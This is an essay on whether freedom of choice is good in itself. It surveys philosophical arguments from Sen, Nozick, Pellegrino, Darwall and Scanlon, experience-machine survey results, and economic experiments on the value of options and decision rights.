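# Freedom of Choice as a Good in Itself, and Whether the Future Should Preserve It

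## What does it mean to value choice for its own sake?

Freedom of choice is a central value of liberal political thought. Almost everyone accepts that it is useful, since people with more options tend to get better results. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether choosing one's own life is also good in itself, whatever happiness it brings. Gustafsson (2019), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, argues that it is not, and names the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, the economist Amartya Sen and the political theorist Ian Carter among those who believe it is. If choosing is good in itself, a future that gives everyone the happiest possible life could still lack something important.

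*When and why might choice in public services have intrinsic (dis)value?* (Bhattacharya, 2020) describes two imaginary worlds. In world A, every family picks its school. In world B, an omniscient planner foresees which school each family would pick and assigns it without asking, so every child attends the same school in both worlds. We can extend the example to a whole life by having the planner also settle careers, marriages and homes. Suppose a woman in world B never learns of the planner, and so has exactly the same days and feelings as her counterpart in world A. Is anything about her life worse?

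Pellegrino (2014), in *The Importance of Liberty Is Not in Its Value*, gives a more realistic pair of examples. Vasilij lives in Moscow in the 1970s, agrees wholeheartedly with the Communist Party and doesn't feel coerced. Rose lives in New York, where she is free to follow any politics she likes, and gives her free time to the same cause. Both are perfectly happy. Pellegrino expects most people to rank Rose's life higher and finds that ranking plausible, but still argues that freedom adds no value of its own. So someone can share the intuition without concluding that freedom is valuable in itself. The intuition may also depend on more than the number of options, since Moscow and New York differed in many other ways. A reader who pities Vasilij may be thinking of the dictatorship.

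### The basic terms

A terminal good is good for its own sake, while an instrumental good is good because of what it leads to. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, illustrates the difference with penicillin. A woman wants to give her sister penicillin because she expects it to cure her sister's pneumonia, and she would stop wanting to if she came to believe it would kill her sister. Her wish for her sister to live doesn't depend on any such prediction.

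Philosophers more often call a good in itself an "intrinsic" or "final" good. Korsgaard (2012), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, warns against treating these words as equivalent, because whether a thing is an end or a means is a separate question from whether its goodness is intrinsic or extrinsic. The dispute over choice is about ends and means, though a thing can be both. Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, observes that the economist Milton Friedman defended freedom mainly because it is productive, while James Buchanan, another free-market economist, defended it on grounds that did not depend on its results.

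An option set is the list of alternatives open to a person, exactly one of which will come about. In Gustafsson's example, someone who must decide about insurance faces the set {buy insurance, skip insurance}, and someone whom the law compels to insure faces {buy insurance}. Freedom of choice means having at least two options and being able to settle which one comes about. If it is a terminal good, the larger set can be better to face even for a person who would have bought the insurance anyway. Standard consumer theory has no room for that thought. As Sen points out, if every purchase a shopper could afford became unavailable except the one she was going to make, the theory would record no loss to her at all. (How much freedom a given option set offers is a further problem, with paradoxes of its own.)

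Autonomy means directing one's life by one's own judgment over time. Autonomous people are "part authors" of their lives, a phrase Wall takes up in *Autonomy and Options*. Someone who has many options but is steered by a skilled manipulator has little autonomy. One free decision is not enough either. Wall recalls John Stuart Mill's remarks on women who freely entered polygamous marriages and, in Mill's view, gave up their independence by doing so. They no longer directed the lives they had chosen. But giving up options can also be an exercise of autonomy, as when a person marries or takes a vow.

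Someone who accepts both hedonism and total utilitarianism cannot count choice as a terminal good. Hedonism is the view that pleasant experience is the only terminal good and unpleasant experience the only terminal evil. (Its best-known challenge is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that supplies any experience one likes.) Total utilitarianism is the view that one outcome is better than another exactly when it contains a greater sum of well-being. A person who holds both views must judge the lives in worlds A and B equally good. Darwall (2006), in *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will*, adds that this is true even if people enjoy making decisions, since the value would then come from the enjoyment. Bhattacharya, however, counts the pleasure of choosing as part of the intrinsic value of choice, so a survey showing that people like to choose could support "intrinsic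 value" in Bhattacharya's sense without counting against hedonism.

Total utilitarianism without hedonism does not specify what well-being consists of. A total utilitarian may therefore hold that directing one's own life is part of well-being, a view Darwall attributes to Mill.

### Opportunity and process

Sen divides freedom into an opportunity aspect, which concerns what a person is able to do or be, and a process aspect, which concerns whether she decides for herself. Sen (2005), *Human Rights and Capabilities*, gives the example of Natasha, who has decided after some thought to go out for the evening. If authoritarian guardians of society order her to go out, she does what she would have done anyway, but the process aspect of her freedom suffers because she is compelled. If they instead keep her at home polishing other people's shoes, both aspects suffer, because she neither decides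 for herself nor gets an evening she would have picked.

Opportunity can also shrink without anyone giving orders. A labourer may go hungry because wages are low, though nobody stops him from looking for better work. Good opportunities do not make up for every flaw in the process, either. Women tend to live longer than men when both receive the same care, so someone who cared only about equal opportunity for a long life could argue for giving women less medical attention. Sen thinks fairness in the process could sensibly override that argument.

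The woman in world B resembles Natasha when she is ordered out of doors. She gets what she would have picked, and her loss is mainly one of process. She may also lose some opportunity, because Sen allows that a plausible account of opportunity may include having alternatives, even those a person turns down. Mahatma Gandhi on hunger strike ate as little as a man starving in a famine, but Gandhi could have eaten. In the 1987 lecture, Sen proposes including the available alternatives in the description of what happens. Let x/S stand for choosing x from the option set S. If someone else reduces a person's options from S to a smaller set T that still contains x, the person may still end up with x, but x/S has become x/T.

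If the description of an option includes the choice, the lives in worlds A and B contain different events. Gustafsson prefers to leave the choice out, but it matters little which description we use. Either way, a difference in value between fasting and starving has to come from what the person could have done instead.

### Four claims about the value of choice

At least four claims could explain why the woman in world A seems better placed than her counterpart, and people often confuse them. The claims have different implications when freedom and happiness conflict, as they do in a different example. Anna would choose to take over her parents' farm, but the planner knows she would be happier as a pharmacist. Would it be an improvement to assign her to the pharmacy, and may the planner do it?

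Perhaps choosing is part of the chooser's own well-being. Wall assumes this, treating autonomy as one ingredient of a good life, alongside others such as knowledge and achievement, that benefits a person whether or not she cares about it. On this view, Anna loses something when the planner decides for her, even if she never feels the loss. But her loss can be weighed against gains in her happiness, since both affect her well-being. The planner should let her choose if the pharmacy would make her only slightly happier, but assigning her to the pharmacy may be better for her if the farm would make her miserable. This view contradicts hedonism but is compatible with total utilitarianism.

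Others may hold that choice makes the world better regardless of who benefits, much as some people think an untouched forest does. Suikkanen's *Consequentialist Options* describes one way this could happen. A poet and a computer producing words at random could write identical poems, but only the poet's poem expresses somebody's thoughts, because the poet chose the words. The whole made up of thoughts, choices and poem may be worth more than the text alone. Suikkanen also gives a numerical example, in which Jill's charity work is worth 200 units if morality requires it of her. A trip to Paris would be worth 150 if she were required to go, but 210 if she were permitted to choose between the trip and the charity work. The added 60 makes the trip worth more than the required charity work. Suikkanen chose these numbers to illustrate the structure, and part of the 60 could be Jill's pleasure in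 choosing, which a hedonist would also count.

On this better-world claim, Anna's choice of the farm has some weight even if it does nothing for her. But that weight is a quantity to promote, and Darwall points out an awkward consequence. Suppose B would be so shocked to see you interfere with A's autonomy that B would leave C's alone. There will be one interference whatever you do, so the value of autonomous outcomes gives you no reason to hold back. If your interference would prevent two others, the same reasoning favours interfering. Anyone who values choice only as a feature of good outcomes therefore has to accept that the planner should sometimes override Anna to protect other people's choices.

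Many people will reply that the planner has no business deciding for Anna in the first place. This is a different claim, that choice is a right, which limits what others may do. Darwall argues for it with the case of a middle-aged daughter who comes home to her parents. The parents might fully count her autonomy as part of her welfare and still conclude that she would be better off if they nagged her into eating her broccoli. Darwall objects that they should not be reasoning this way at all, even if they are right about the broccoli, because she has the authority to decide such things for herself. If choice is a right, the planner must not assign Anna the pharmacy merely because she would be happier there, or to stop a second planner from interfering with someone else. Darwall allows other considerations to count against this reason not to interfere, so the need to prevent a large enough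 disaster might still outweigh it.

A right to choose does not show that choice is a terminal good. Someone can believe that Anna's life would go better in every respect at the pharmacy and still believe that nobody has the right to put her there. The right to choose also does not apply when no other person is at fault. Wall discusses the philosopher Joseph Raz's case of a man who has fallen into a pit by bad luck and has almost no options, although nobody has wronged him. Some valuable freedoms are also not rights. Sen (2004) gives the example of a person's freedom to achieve tranquillity, which may matter enormously to her, but other people can do too little about it for it to be a human right.

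Pellegrino holds the remaining view, that choice has no value of its own but other goods lose their value without it. He compares three lives. Ludwig is a gifted pianist whose family put him at the keyboard before he could imagine any other life. Franz chose the violin late and became an acclaimed performer, though he is less gifted than Ludwig. Wolfgang freely chose one bizarre scheme after another and achieved nothing. Pellegrino ranks Franz above Ludwig and Ludwig above Wolfgang. He thinks Wolfgang's life is worse because he wasted it freely, whereas if freedom simply added value, Wolfgang's freedom would make his life better. On this account, freedom lets the good in a good life count, or count for more, but does not improve a life with no good in it.

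This condition claim implies that the planner's project may be self-defeating in Anna's case, because the extra happiness might be worth little in a life imposed on her. *Perfectionism and Endorsement Constraint* (Sládeček, 2021) discusses a related thesis, the endorsement constraint, which holds that a person cannot have a valuable life if others impose its values on her against her own convictions.

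The strict form of the condition claim, that unchosen goods are worth nothing, is hard to believe. It would make Ludwig's music worthless, along with the pain relief a doctor gives an unconscious patient. Pellegrino describes freedom both as enabling value and as intensifying it, and ranking Ludwig above Wolfgang requires the second, milder reading. But if choice only intensifies other goods, a sufficiently happy assigned life can be better than a mediocre chosen one, which reopens the planner's case.

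### Value pluralism, plural futures and variety

Three other ideas often appear alongside the defence of choice. Value pluralism is the view that there are several terminal goods, none of which reduces to another. A plural future is one in which communities or people with different value systems live side by side. Variety is difference among the lives or experiences that exist, whether or not anyone chose it.

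Value pluralism is connected with choice. If careers in medicine and music realise different goods, and there is no correct exchange rate between those goods, then a reasonable person may prefer either career, and she has something to decide. Gustafsson finds this thought in both Berlin and Raz. But value pluralism is a thesis about what is good, and it could be true even in a monoculture, a future in which everyone lives the same kind of life. The people in that future could all believe, correctly, that friendship, knowledge and pleasure are separate terminal goods, agree on how much of each to pursue, and live identical lives in pursuit of them. Their world would have only one value system and no variety in how people live.

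Two neighbouring villages could grow the same crops and keep the same day of rest for different reasons. People in one village believe God commands it, while people in the other do it because it keeps them content, and they think contentment is all that matters. This would be a small-scale example of a plural future with hardly any variety, since the villagers differ in little besides their reasons. Hedonism could still be true, in which case value pluralism would be false and the devout villagers would be mistaken about what is good.

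Variety can also exist alone. If hedonism were true and everyone accepted it, a planner could assign one person a fisherman's life and another a mathematician's, with equal pleasure in each. The lives could differ widely even though everyone shared one value system, pleasure was the only terminal good, and nobody had chosen their own life.

Sen shows that valuing choice is different from valuing variety, though defenders of tradition sometimes treat them as one cause. There is a strong case for an immigrant's freedom to keep her ancestral customs, but it does not imply that she should keep them whether or not she wants to. If all the immigrants in a city freely gave up their customs, variety would fall without any violation of their freedom, and a law compelling them to continue would preserve variety by restricting their choice. However, their grandchildren might have fewer ways of life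 to choose from, so even someone who values only choice has an instrumental reason to care when a way of life disappears.

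## Does choice matter apart from the happiness it brings?

People want to choose, but perhaps only because choosing usually makes them happier. To show that choice is good in itself, its defenders need a case in which two people are equally happy and the one who chose more of their life has the better life. Philosophers have proposed several comparisons roughly like this, but most also change things other than choice.

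### The experience machine

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagines neuropsychologists who can stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while you float in a tank with electrodes attached. You pick your experiences for the next two years from a large library, then come out for ten minutes or ten hours to pick the next batch. Inside, you don't know you are in a tank. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay outside and look after them. Nozick expects you to refuse, and the refusal supports an argument against hedonism:

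1. If only experience matters to how well a life goes, a life in the machine is at least as good for you as any life outside it.
2. Most people judge that a life in the machine would be worse for them.
3. The best explanation of their judgement is that something besides experience matters.
4. So something besides experience matters.

Most of the dispute is about the third premise. Without it, the argument would move directly from what people prefer to what is valuable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* uses wealth to show why this is a mistake. Most people value wealth, but it doesn't follow that those who don't are wrong.

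Nozick suggests several things we want besides experience. We want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. We want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor kind. We also want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made. He also imagines a machine that would turn you into whoever you wished to be, and another that would produce in the world any result you would have produced. He is most disturbed that all three machines would live our lives for us. In 1989 he addresses choice directly. He thinks a person on the experience machine would make no choices, and that part of what we want is to choose in fact, "not merely the appearance of that."

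Nozick's own examples suggest that choice plays a small part in most refusals of the machine, though a person might refuse it because she values choice. His customer chooses from far more experiences than any real person could, so someone who cared only about selecting what to experience would have a reason to plug in. Nozick also describes a happy life that rests on deception, in which critics only pretend to admire a person's art and a seemingly faithful spouse is having affairs. Few parents would wish that life on a child, yet the deceived artist still makes her own decisions about real paintings and a real marriage. If that life repels us, we object to illusion even when people can still choose, and we would probably refuse the machine even if choice had no value of its own.

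### The discovery pill and the puppet master

In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Yudkowsky (2007) recalls a conversation with the futurist Greg Stock, who predicted that pills simulating the joy of scientific discovery would soon replace the real thing. Yudkowsky agreed that such pills were probably possible. He said he would make sure never to take them, and he was surprised that this surprised Stock.

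Yudkowsky's main argument in the essay is that happiness could result from every act, and even be the most important result, without being the only reason people act. A hedonist who claims that all value reduces to happiness would have to prove that happiness is the only result that matters. When Yudkowsky takes an ibuprofen while writing a blog post, for example, he wants the headache gone both for its own sake and so that he can finish the post. Similarly, a scientist can want a discovery both for the joy it brings and for other reasons. If she would turn down a pill that gave her the same joy, then joy was not her only reason.

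This is a good reply to psychological hedonism, the theory that people ultimately pursue only pleasure. But a hedonist about value can accept all of it, agreeing that scientists want real discoveries while denying that their wanting makes discoveries good in themselves.

Yudkowsky would judge humanity's long-run future partly by whether people got where they are by their own efforts. He might think less of an otherwise identical outcome if a hidden puppet master had brought it about, even if nobody ever noticed. He returned to this worry in *Free to Optimize* (2009). The puppet master case comes closer to isolating choice than the tank does, because the people in it have real friends and live in real houses. But a puppet master also deceives people about the causes of their lives, takes away some of the credit for their successes, and holds power over them, and we might object to any of these.

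Yudkowsky thinks objective goods have full value only when someone enjoys them. He would not value a screensaver producing beautiful pictures in a closed room, and he says his intuition requires "both the objective and subjective component." His position is close to Pellegrino's view that freedom and other goods depend on each other for their worth. On his view, we also can't measure the value of freedom by imagining a life with the happiness removed.

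### Acts that need alternatives

Sen's comparison of Gandhi's hunger strike with starvation in a famine supports a more precise argument:

1. Fasting can have a value that starving lacks, even when both people eat equally little.
2. The difference between them is that the person who fasts could have eaten.
3. So an option that someone turns down can affect the value of what she does.

Sen adds that choosing may itself be an important "functioning", his word for the things a person does or is, such as being well nourished. He finds a precedent in Aristotle, who held that the lower animals act voluntarily but do not choose.

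The second premise leaves out that someone on a fast usually has a cause to fast for, and that he can stop if his health fails, which is an ordinary instrumental benefit of having food nearby. To remove that benefit, suppose that a thief empties the man's larder on the first night of a week-long fast and refills it on the last, and that the man never looks inside or comes close to needing a meal. Sen writes that self-denial is impossible when there is nothing to sacrifice, so he would presumably say that the man only believed he was fasting. But the man's resolve was as firm as it would have been with a full larder, and most people would admire it just as much. If they are right to, then much of the value of a fast lies in the refusal, and having food available matters less than the argument implies.

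Even if the argument works, it covers a limited class of acts. A person can fast, give a gift or forgive a debt only if they could do otherwise, so anyone who values these acts has to value the alternatives they require. Fasting requires having food available, but having more kinds of food would not make the fast better. The argument also leaves open whether a woman loses anything when someone else picks her career.

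In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon gives three reasons a person can have for wanting outcomes to depend on her choices. The first is instrumental. A diner knows her own appetite better than the waiter does, so she is more likely to get a meal she likes if she orders it herself, though this reason weakens if she can't read the menu. The second is what Scanlon calls representative value. He wants to choose the pictures for his own walls, even if an expert would choose better ones, because he wants them to reflect his taste, and a present to his wife means something different if he picked it himself. The third is symbolic value. When adults normally make a certain decision for themselves, to refuse to let one of them make it is to treat her as incompetent.

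We can test these reasons against the planner from world B, who foresees every choice and assigns the result. The instrumental reason no longer applies, because the planner never gets an order wrong. The symbolic reason is weaker, because the planner assigns everyone's life and so singles nobody out. The representative reason still holds, because a husband whose planner sends his wife the scarf he would have bought has not chosen a present for her.

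Scanlon's account explains why people care so much about choosing a husband and so little about choosing an electricity supplier, a difference that would be puzzling if every choice had the same terminal value. But representative value depends on what a particular choice can express, so it doesn't support the idea that choice is good wherever it occurs. A hedonist will also ask what the husband has lost if neither he nor his wife ever finds out about the planner.

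### A case in which only choice varies

Ines and Marta apply to the same apprenticeship office, and both rank carpentry above gardening. The office tosses a coin for each applicant. On heads, it gives her the trade she ranked first, and on tails, it picks one of the two trades at random. Every applicant knows the rules, but none ever learns how her own coin landed. Ines gets heads and becomes a carpenter because she asked to. Marta gets tails, and the office happens to pick carpentry. The two women make equally good furniture for equally satisfied customers, and they are equally happy for the rest of their lives.

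The only difference between the two women is that Ines's choice settled her trade and Marta's did not. Neither lives in a tank or has a puppet master. Neither is deceived, since both know that the hat may have decided for them. (Each can work out from having become a carpenter that the odds are two to one that the office followed her form.) They also do the same amount of good, which matters because, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer think people prefer a real life to an identical simulated one partly because the real one contributes something to the world.

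Anyone who thinks Ines's life went even slightly better has a counterexample to hedonism that doesn't depend on reality or on other people's power. But the intuition is weak. Many readers who would never enter the tank will feel nothing on Marta's behalf, which suggests that most of the horror at the tank and the puppet master is a reaction to illusion and manipulation.

One coin toss is a small part of a life, though. Suppose the office also decides where Marta lives and whether she has children, her coin comes up tails every time, and the draw from the hat always matches what she wrote on the form. She gets everything she asked for but brings none of it about. More people will now feel that something is missing, and they might say that her life is lucky but not her own. She lacks autonomy on a scale that a single decision can't show. But such luck is so outlandish that our reactions to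 it may be no more reliable than our reactions to the tank.

We can also take away an alternative without changing the person's motives. In the discussion under *Intrinsic value of choice*, a blog post about Gustafsson's paper, a commenter imagines that someone quietly locks a sleeper's bedroom door and unlocks it just as he wakes. John Locke had an older and better version, in which a man who is awake finds himself in a locked room with a person he has longed to see, and gladly stays. If a jammed latch keeps the door shut, so that there is no jailer to resent, and he never thinks about the door, it is hard to believe that having one option instead of two makes his evening any worse. But he stays because he wants to, whereas wanting to be a carpenter was not why Marta became one. Together, the two cases suggest that if choice has terminal value, more of it lies in having one's life follow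 from one's own decisions than in having alternatives one never considers.

### How a hedonist can explain the intuition

A hedonist must say that Ines and Marta have equally good lives. She then needs to explain why anyone would think otherwise.

Her simplest explanation is that choosing feels good and being overruled feels bad. One commenter under the same blog post likes cheese pizza but would hate to be force-fed it, and wants to feel in charge of life. Another replies that the value there lies in the feeling, and that an AI programmed to believe it was in control would have that feeling without having any options. Experiments in which people pay to keep control suggest that the liking for choice is strong. These feelings may explain most of what people say about choice in daily life, but they can't directly explain a preference between Ines and Marta, who feel the same. To explain that,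 the hedonist has to add that readers don't follow the instructions and instead imagine Marta finding out how her coin fell. She has some evidence for this. When Dan Weijers, a philosopher then at Victoria University of Wellington, asked students about Nozick's experience machine, about a third of those who refused it gave reasons that broke the rules of the case, such as a fear that the machine would malfunction.

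A deeper explanation is that people come to want choice for itself because it usually benefits them. People who decide for themselves generally do better than people whose lives others arrange. Someone who learns this repeatedly will stop calculating the benefits and simply want to choose. Another of the blog's commenters suggests that treating a useful thing as good in itself saves mental effort. She will then feel that choice matters even when it brings no benefit. But she would feel this whether or not choice was a terminal good, so the feeling is no evidence that it is one. In 2000, the philosopher Matthew Silverstein made a related argument about the machine, that even the wish to stay in reality comes from the pursuit of pleasure.

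The Internet Encyclopedia objects that Silverstein's version needs pleasure to lie behind every desire, and that people who refuse the machine look like counterexamples. The general argument doesn't need so strong a claim, but it may prove too much. Natural selection presumably made us prize pleasure because pleasure went with food, sex and safety, so by the same reasoning our conviction that pleasure is good would be no evidence that it is. A hedonist can answer that pleasure is different because anyone who feels it is directly aware that it is good, without relying on intuitions about imaginary lives. If that is false, the argument threatens the case for every terminal good, including pleasure.

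A more radical sceptic doubts that anyone values freedom for its own sake. Freedom is complicated to detect, since it depends on other people's intentions and on events that never happen, so the sceptic argues that evolution is unlikely to have built it into the brain as a goal. Evolution would more plausibly have produced something like an alarm that goes off when a person notices a constraint. People would really want the alarm to stay quiet, though they would sincerely report that they value freedom. The theory fits the fact that manacles enrage people while compulsory schooling, which restricts them for years, mostly doesn't.

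If a man told you he had secretly restricted the movements of a dozen strangers who would never notice, you would probably object, even though none of the strangers felt any alarm. The sceptic can reply that you feel alarm yourself. But a mother also feels alarm when her child is in danger, and she would refuse a pill that took the feeling away while the danger remained. Nobody concludes that she values only her peace of mind, even though a child's safety is also complicated to detect. The sceptic is right that a person can't tell by introspection whether she values freedom itself or the feeling of it. That is a point about psychology, however, and freedom could be good even if nobody had ever valued it for its own sake.

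### Attachment to the status quo, and the surveys

People often irrationally prefer to keep what they have. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, cites an experiment in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random, and only about 10% swapped when they could do so for free. Nozick asks his readers to give up the life they have for one they don't know, and perhaps they refuse for much the same reason the students kept what they were given.

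Felipe De Brigard tested this in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010) by reversing the case. He asked respondents to imagine learning that a mix-up had left them living in an experience machine all along. The apology, as quoted in *a response to experience machine* (2022), was "You were not supposed to be connected; someone else was." Respondents could stay connected, with no memory of being told, or go back to their real lives. Some read that in reality they were prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and others that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

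This makes the machine the status quo, so the bias favours staying in it. In *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!*, Weijers (2014) tried to remove the bias in both directions. In August 2012 he gave first-year marketing and philosophy students one of seven scenarios each. In his preferred scenario, a stranger named Boris has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had nearly all his most enjoyable experiences in the machine. Students had to say which life would be best for Boris, ignoring the effects on anyone else.

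Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objected that Boris's two lives are not equally pleasant. A person might think reality good in itself and still advise Boris to take the machine because its extra pleasure outweighs the value of reality. So Rowland gave 81 people recruited online a version in which Boris would be equally happy either way. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, asked some American adults about entering a more enjoyable machine themselves, and asked others the same question but added that their family and friends had all entered machines of their own.

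| Survey | What respondents considered | Sample | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers (2014) | Entering Nozick's original machine | 79 | 16% |
| De Brigard (2010) | Staying in the machine or leaving for prison | 24 | 87% |
| De Brigard (2010) | Staying in the machine or leaving for Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| Weijers (2014) | Boris, happier in the machine | 77 | 54.5% |
| Rowland | Boris, equally happy either way | 81 | 10% |
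| Weijers (2018) | Entering a more enjoyable machine | 140 | 42% |
| Weijers (2018) | The same, with family and friends in machines | 101 | 68% |

(Rowland gives the sample for Weijers's Boris case as 82, but Weijers's notes say 77, which fits the percentage.)

These results make it hard to conclude that people refuse Nozick's machine simply because they prefer reality. They don't give hedonism much support either. Half of De Brigard's Monaco group turned down a life that was both real and very pleasant, which is odd if they cared only about pleasure. According to the philosopher Basil Smith, whose explanation Weijers summarises in *There's No Place Like Home* (2019), people are rationally holding on to things they value, such as the people and places they know. The jump from 42% to 68% fits this, since reality lost much of its appeal once it no longer contained respondents' families and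 friends. De Brigard, however, still pointed to status quo bias and risk aversion in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025).

Rowland's finding that 90% of respondents chose reality looks like the best evidence against hedonism, but it has two weaknesses. Respondents were not given the option "it makes no difference", which is the answer a convinced hedonist would give. Rowland replies that only one of the 73 who chose reality explained the choice in that way. The second weakness is harder to fix. When happiness is equal, reality requires no sacrifice from Boris, so anyone with the slightest doubt about hedonism should choose it just in case. The result therefore can't show how much reality matters to people, or whether they chose it from firm conviction or only as a precaution.

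Acceptance also rose from 29% to 53% when Hindriks and Douven offered people a pleasure-giving pill instead of the machine (*Nozick's experience machine*, 2018). A person on the pill still perceives the real world, and presumably still makes real decisions in it, so either fact could explain the rise.

Surveys like these can weaken Nozick's argument by showing that people's judgements shift with details that shouldn't matter. But surveys can't settle what is valuable, since a majority may be mistaken. Asking only philosophers would not help much. In a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, reviewed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers were only slightly more consistent than other people across different versions of the case.

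None of these surveys set out to isolate choice. Both Weijers and Rowland told respondents that people in the machine only felt as if they were making autonomous decisions, so respondents who favored reality may have wanted real choices, real friends or real achievements. The closest thing to a test of choice alone is a change in wording between two versions of Weijers's Boris case. In the earlier version, which he ran in 2011, people in the machine really did make autonomous decisions, and 75 of 124 students (about 60%) chose the machine for Boris, according to his notes. When he changed the text so that the decisions only felt autonomous, 54.5% chose it. Support fell, as one would expect if people value choosing, but different students answered in different years, and with samples of this size a gap of six points could easily be chance.

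## Do people value choice itself, and does more of it help them?

The surveys about the experience machine don't separate how much people value choice from how much they value reality and achievement. Economists have tested attitudes to choice more directly, using decisions about hospitals and small sums of money.

### Judging other people's options

For *Freedom counts* (2025), Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues surveyed 4,902 people in ten countries, including Brazil, China, Turkey and the United States. Respondents read about Mr Green and Mr Yellow, two identical men who each need a low-risk operation and four days in hospital to recover. Their insurance plans cover different hospitals. The doctors are equally good everywhere, but an independent agency has rated each hospital's staff and comfort from 1% to 100%. In one comparison, Mr Green's plan covers a single hospital, rated 80% for staff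 and 75% for comfort. Mr Yellow's plan covers that hospital and another rated 71% for staff and 89% for comfort.

For each of 15 such pairs, respondents said which man had more freedom of choice, which hospital was best, and who had the better plan, all things considered. In standard economics, a plan is as good as the best hospital on it. Suppose a respondent says that Mr Yellow has more freedom and the better plan, but that Mr Green's best hospital is at least as good as any of Mr Yellow's. The quality of Mr Yellow's best hospital can't be her reason for preferring his plan. Ferreira and colleagues take such an answer as a sign that she values freedom for its own sake.

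Respondents had about seven opportunities on average to give this kind of answer, and they gave it 48% of the time. Among those who had at least one opportunity, 85% gave it at least once. Among those who had to compare a freer plan with one they thought had a strictly better hospital, 34% still preferred the freer plan at least once.

Random answers could explain much of the 85%, but not the 58% of respondents who favoured the freer plan three or more times. Ferreira and colleagues estimate that the average respondent answered the question about the better plan at random roughly 30% of the time. A third of random answers would favour the freer plan, so a respondent with no interest in freedom would favour it by accident about one time in ten. Over seven opportunities, she would have about a 52% chance (1 − 0.9⁷) of doing so at least once, but only about a 3% chance of doing so three or more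 times.

| What the longer list offers | Longer list gives more freedom | Longer list is the better plan | Shorter list is the better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| One extra hospital, with worse staff but more comfort | 79% | 60% | 8% |
| One extra hospital, far worse than the two already listed | 55% | 25% | 28% |
| One extra hospital, when an excellent one is already listed | 68% | 25% | 11% |
| Three hospitals, all slightly worse than the only one on the shorter list | 73% | 29% | 52% |
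| Three hospitals, all much worse than the only one on the shorter list | 69% | 16% | 73% |

(The remaining respondents in each row called the plans equally good or, for freedom, either called them equal or chose the shorter list.)

An extra hospital could be useful because the patient's tastes might differ from the respondent's, or the hospital might be closer to his home. Ferreira and colleagues reply that neither reason would probably make anyone want the far worse hospital, which scored 20% for staff and 30% for comfort. Yet of the respondents who thought this hospital added freedom without improving on the best one, 49% also thought it made the plan better. This is a good reply, but even a terrible hospital is useful if the others are full. Respondents also answered all three questions on one screen, so the question about freedom may have prompted some of them to give freedom weight.

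People may also judge differently when the options are their own. In a laboratory experiment by Fabrice Le Lec and Benoît Tarroux (2020), participants valued a menu less than its best item alone. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that the participants feared choosing badly from the longer menu. Some survey respondents may have had a similar fear on behalf of the patients, since slightly more of them preferred the plan without the terrible hospital than preferred the plan with it.

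The survey also shows what people mean by freedom. Ferreira and colleagues compared each person's 15 answers with 23 rules from the theoretical literature and picked the rule that fitted best. When respondents judged freedom, 68% fitted rules based mainly on the number of options. The simplest of these rules, which just counts the options and which economists have derived from a few axioms, fitted 38% of respondents. Only 11% judged freedom mainly by the best option, and 3% fitted rules that consider which options a reasonable person might prefer, an idea popular among theorists. When respondents judged the plans overall, 37% went mainly by the best hospital and 16% by the number of hospitals, and no single rule fitted more than 14%.

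Most people seem to distinguish how free someone is from how well off they are. They say that a useless option makes a person freer, and many add that it does the person no good. The pattern was similar across the ten countries, though the share who judged freedom mainly by the number of options ranged from 57% in Japan and China to 81% in Portugal.

### What people will pay for control

People give up nothing by saying that a stranger should have more hospitals. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) measured how much money people would give up to keep a decision for themselves. *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux, 2020) repeated the experiment, and one of its games shows how it works.

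A "principal" holds the right to run a risky project and can hand that right to an "agent". Whoever holds the right picks one of two projects and an effort level E between 0 and 100, which is also the percentage chance of success. That effort costs them 0.01E² points. Success pays the principal 220 points if she chose her favourite project and 190 if the agent chose his, while failure pays her 100 either way.

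If the principal keeps control, her best effort level is 60, which costs 36 points. She then has a 60% chance of 184 points and a 40% chance of 64, an average of 136. If she hands over control, she pays nothing for effort. When the agent's effort is 40, she has a 40% chance of 190 and a 60% chance of 100, which also averages 136. A principal who cared only about her average earnings would therefore hand over control to any agent whose effort was at least 40.

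Before she learns the agent's effort, the principal must name the lowest effort at which she would hand over control. She has no reason to exaggerate, because her number doesn't influence the agent and only determines whether she keeps control. Suppose she names 60. At that effort, handing over control would earn her 154 points on average, yet she considers it no better than keeping control and earning 136. She therefore values control at 18 points, the difference between the two.

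But real principals may also dislike risk or care what the other player earns. To allow for this, Bartling and colleagues turned each principal's two alternatives into lotteries with the same payoffs for her and another participant, but no decision to make. Without telling her where the lotteries came from, they asked for the smallest certain sum she would accept instead of each one. She had treated the two alternatives as equally good when control was at stake, so the two sums should be equal if she placed no value on control itself. On average, the lottery based on handing over control was worth about 17% more to principals, so they had been giving up roughly that much to keep control.

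The method relies on people finding their true threshold in a complicated game. If a principal names too high a number because she is confused, her mistake looks like a love of control. Freundt, Herz and Kopp used a simpler task with 1,422 online participants in *Choosing (not) to choose* (2026). Each participant first made ten choices between two lotteries as the prize in one of them changed, which let the researchers find a pair she considered equally good. They then asked whether she would pay to pick from that pair herself or would rather let another participant, who had nothing to gain from the outcome, pick for her. Since she liked both lotteries equally, picking for herself couldn't get her a better one.

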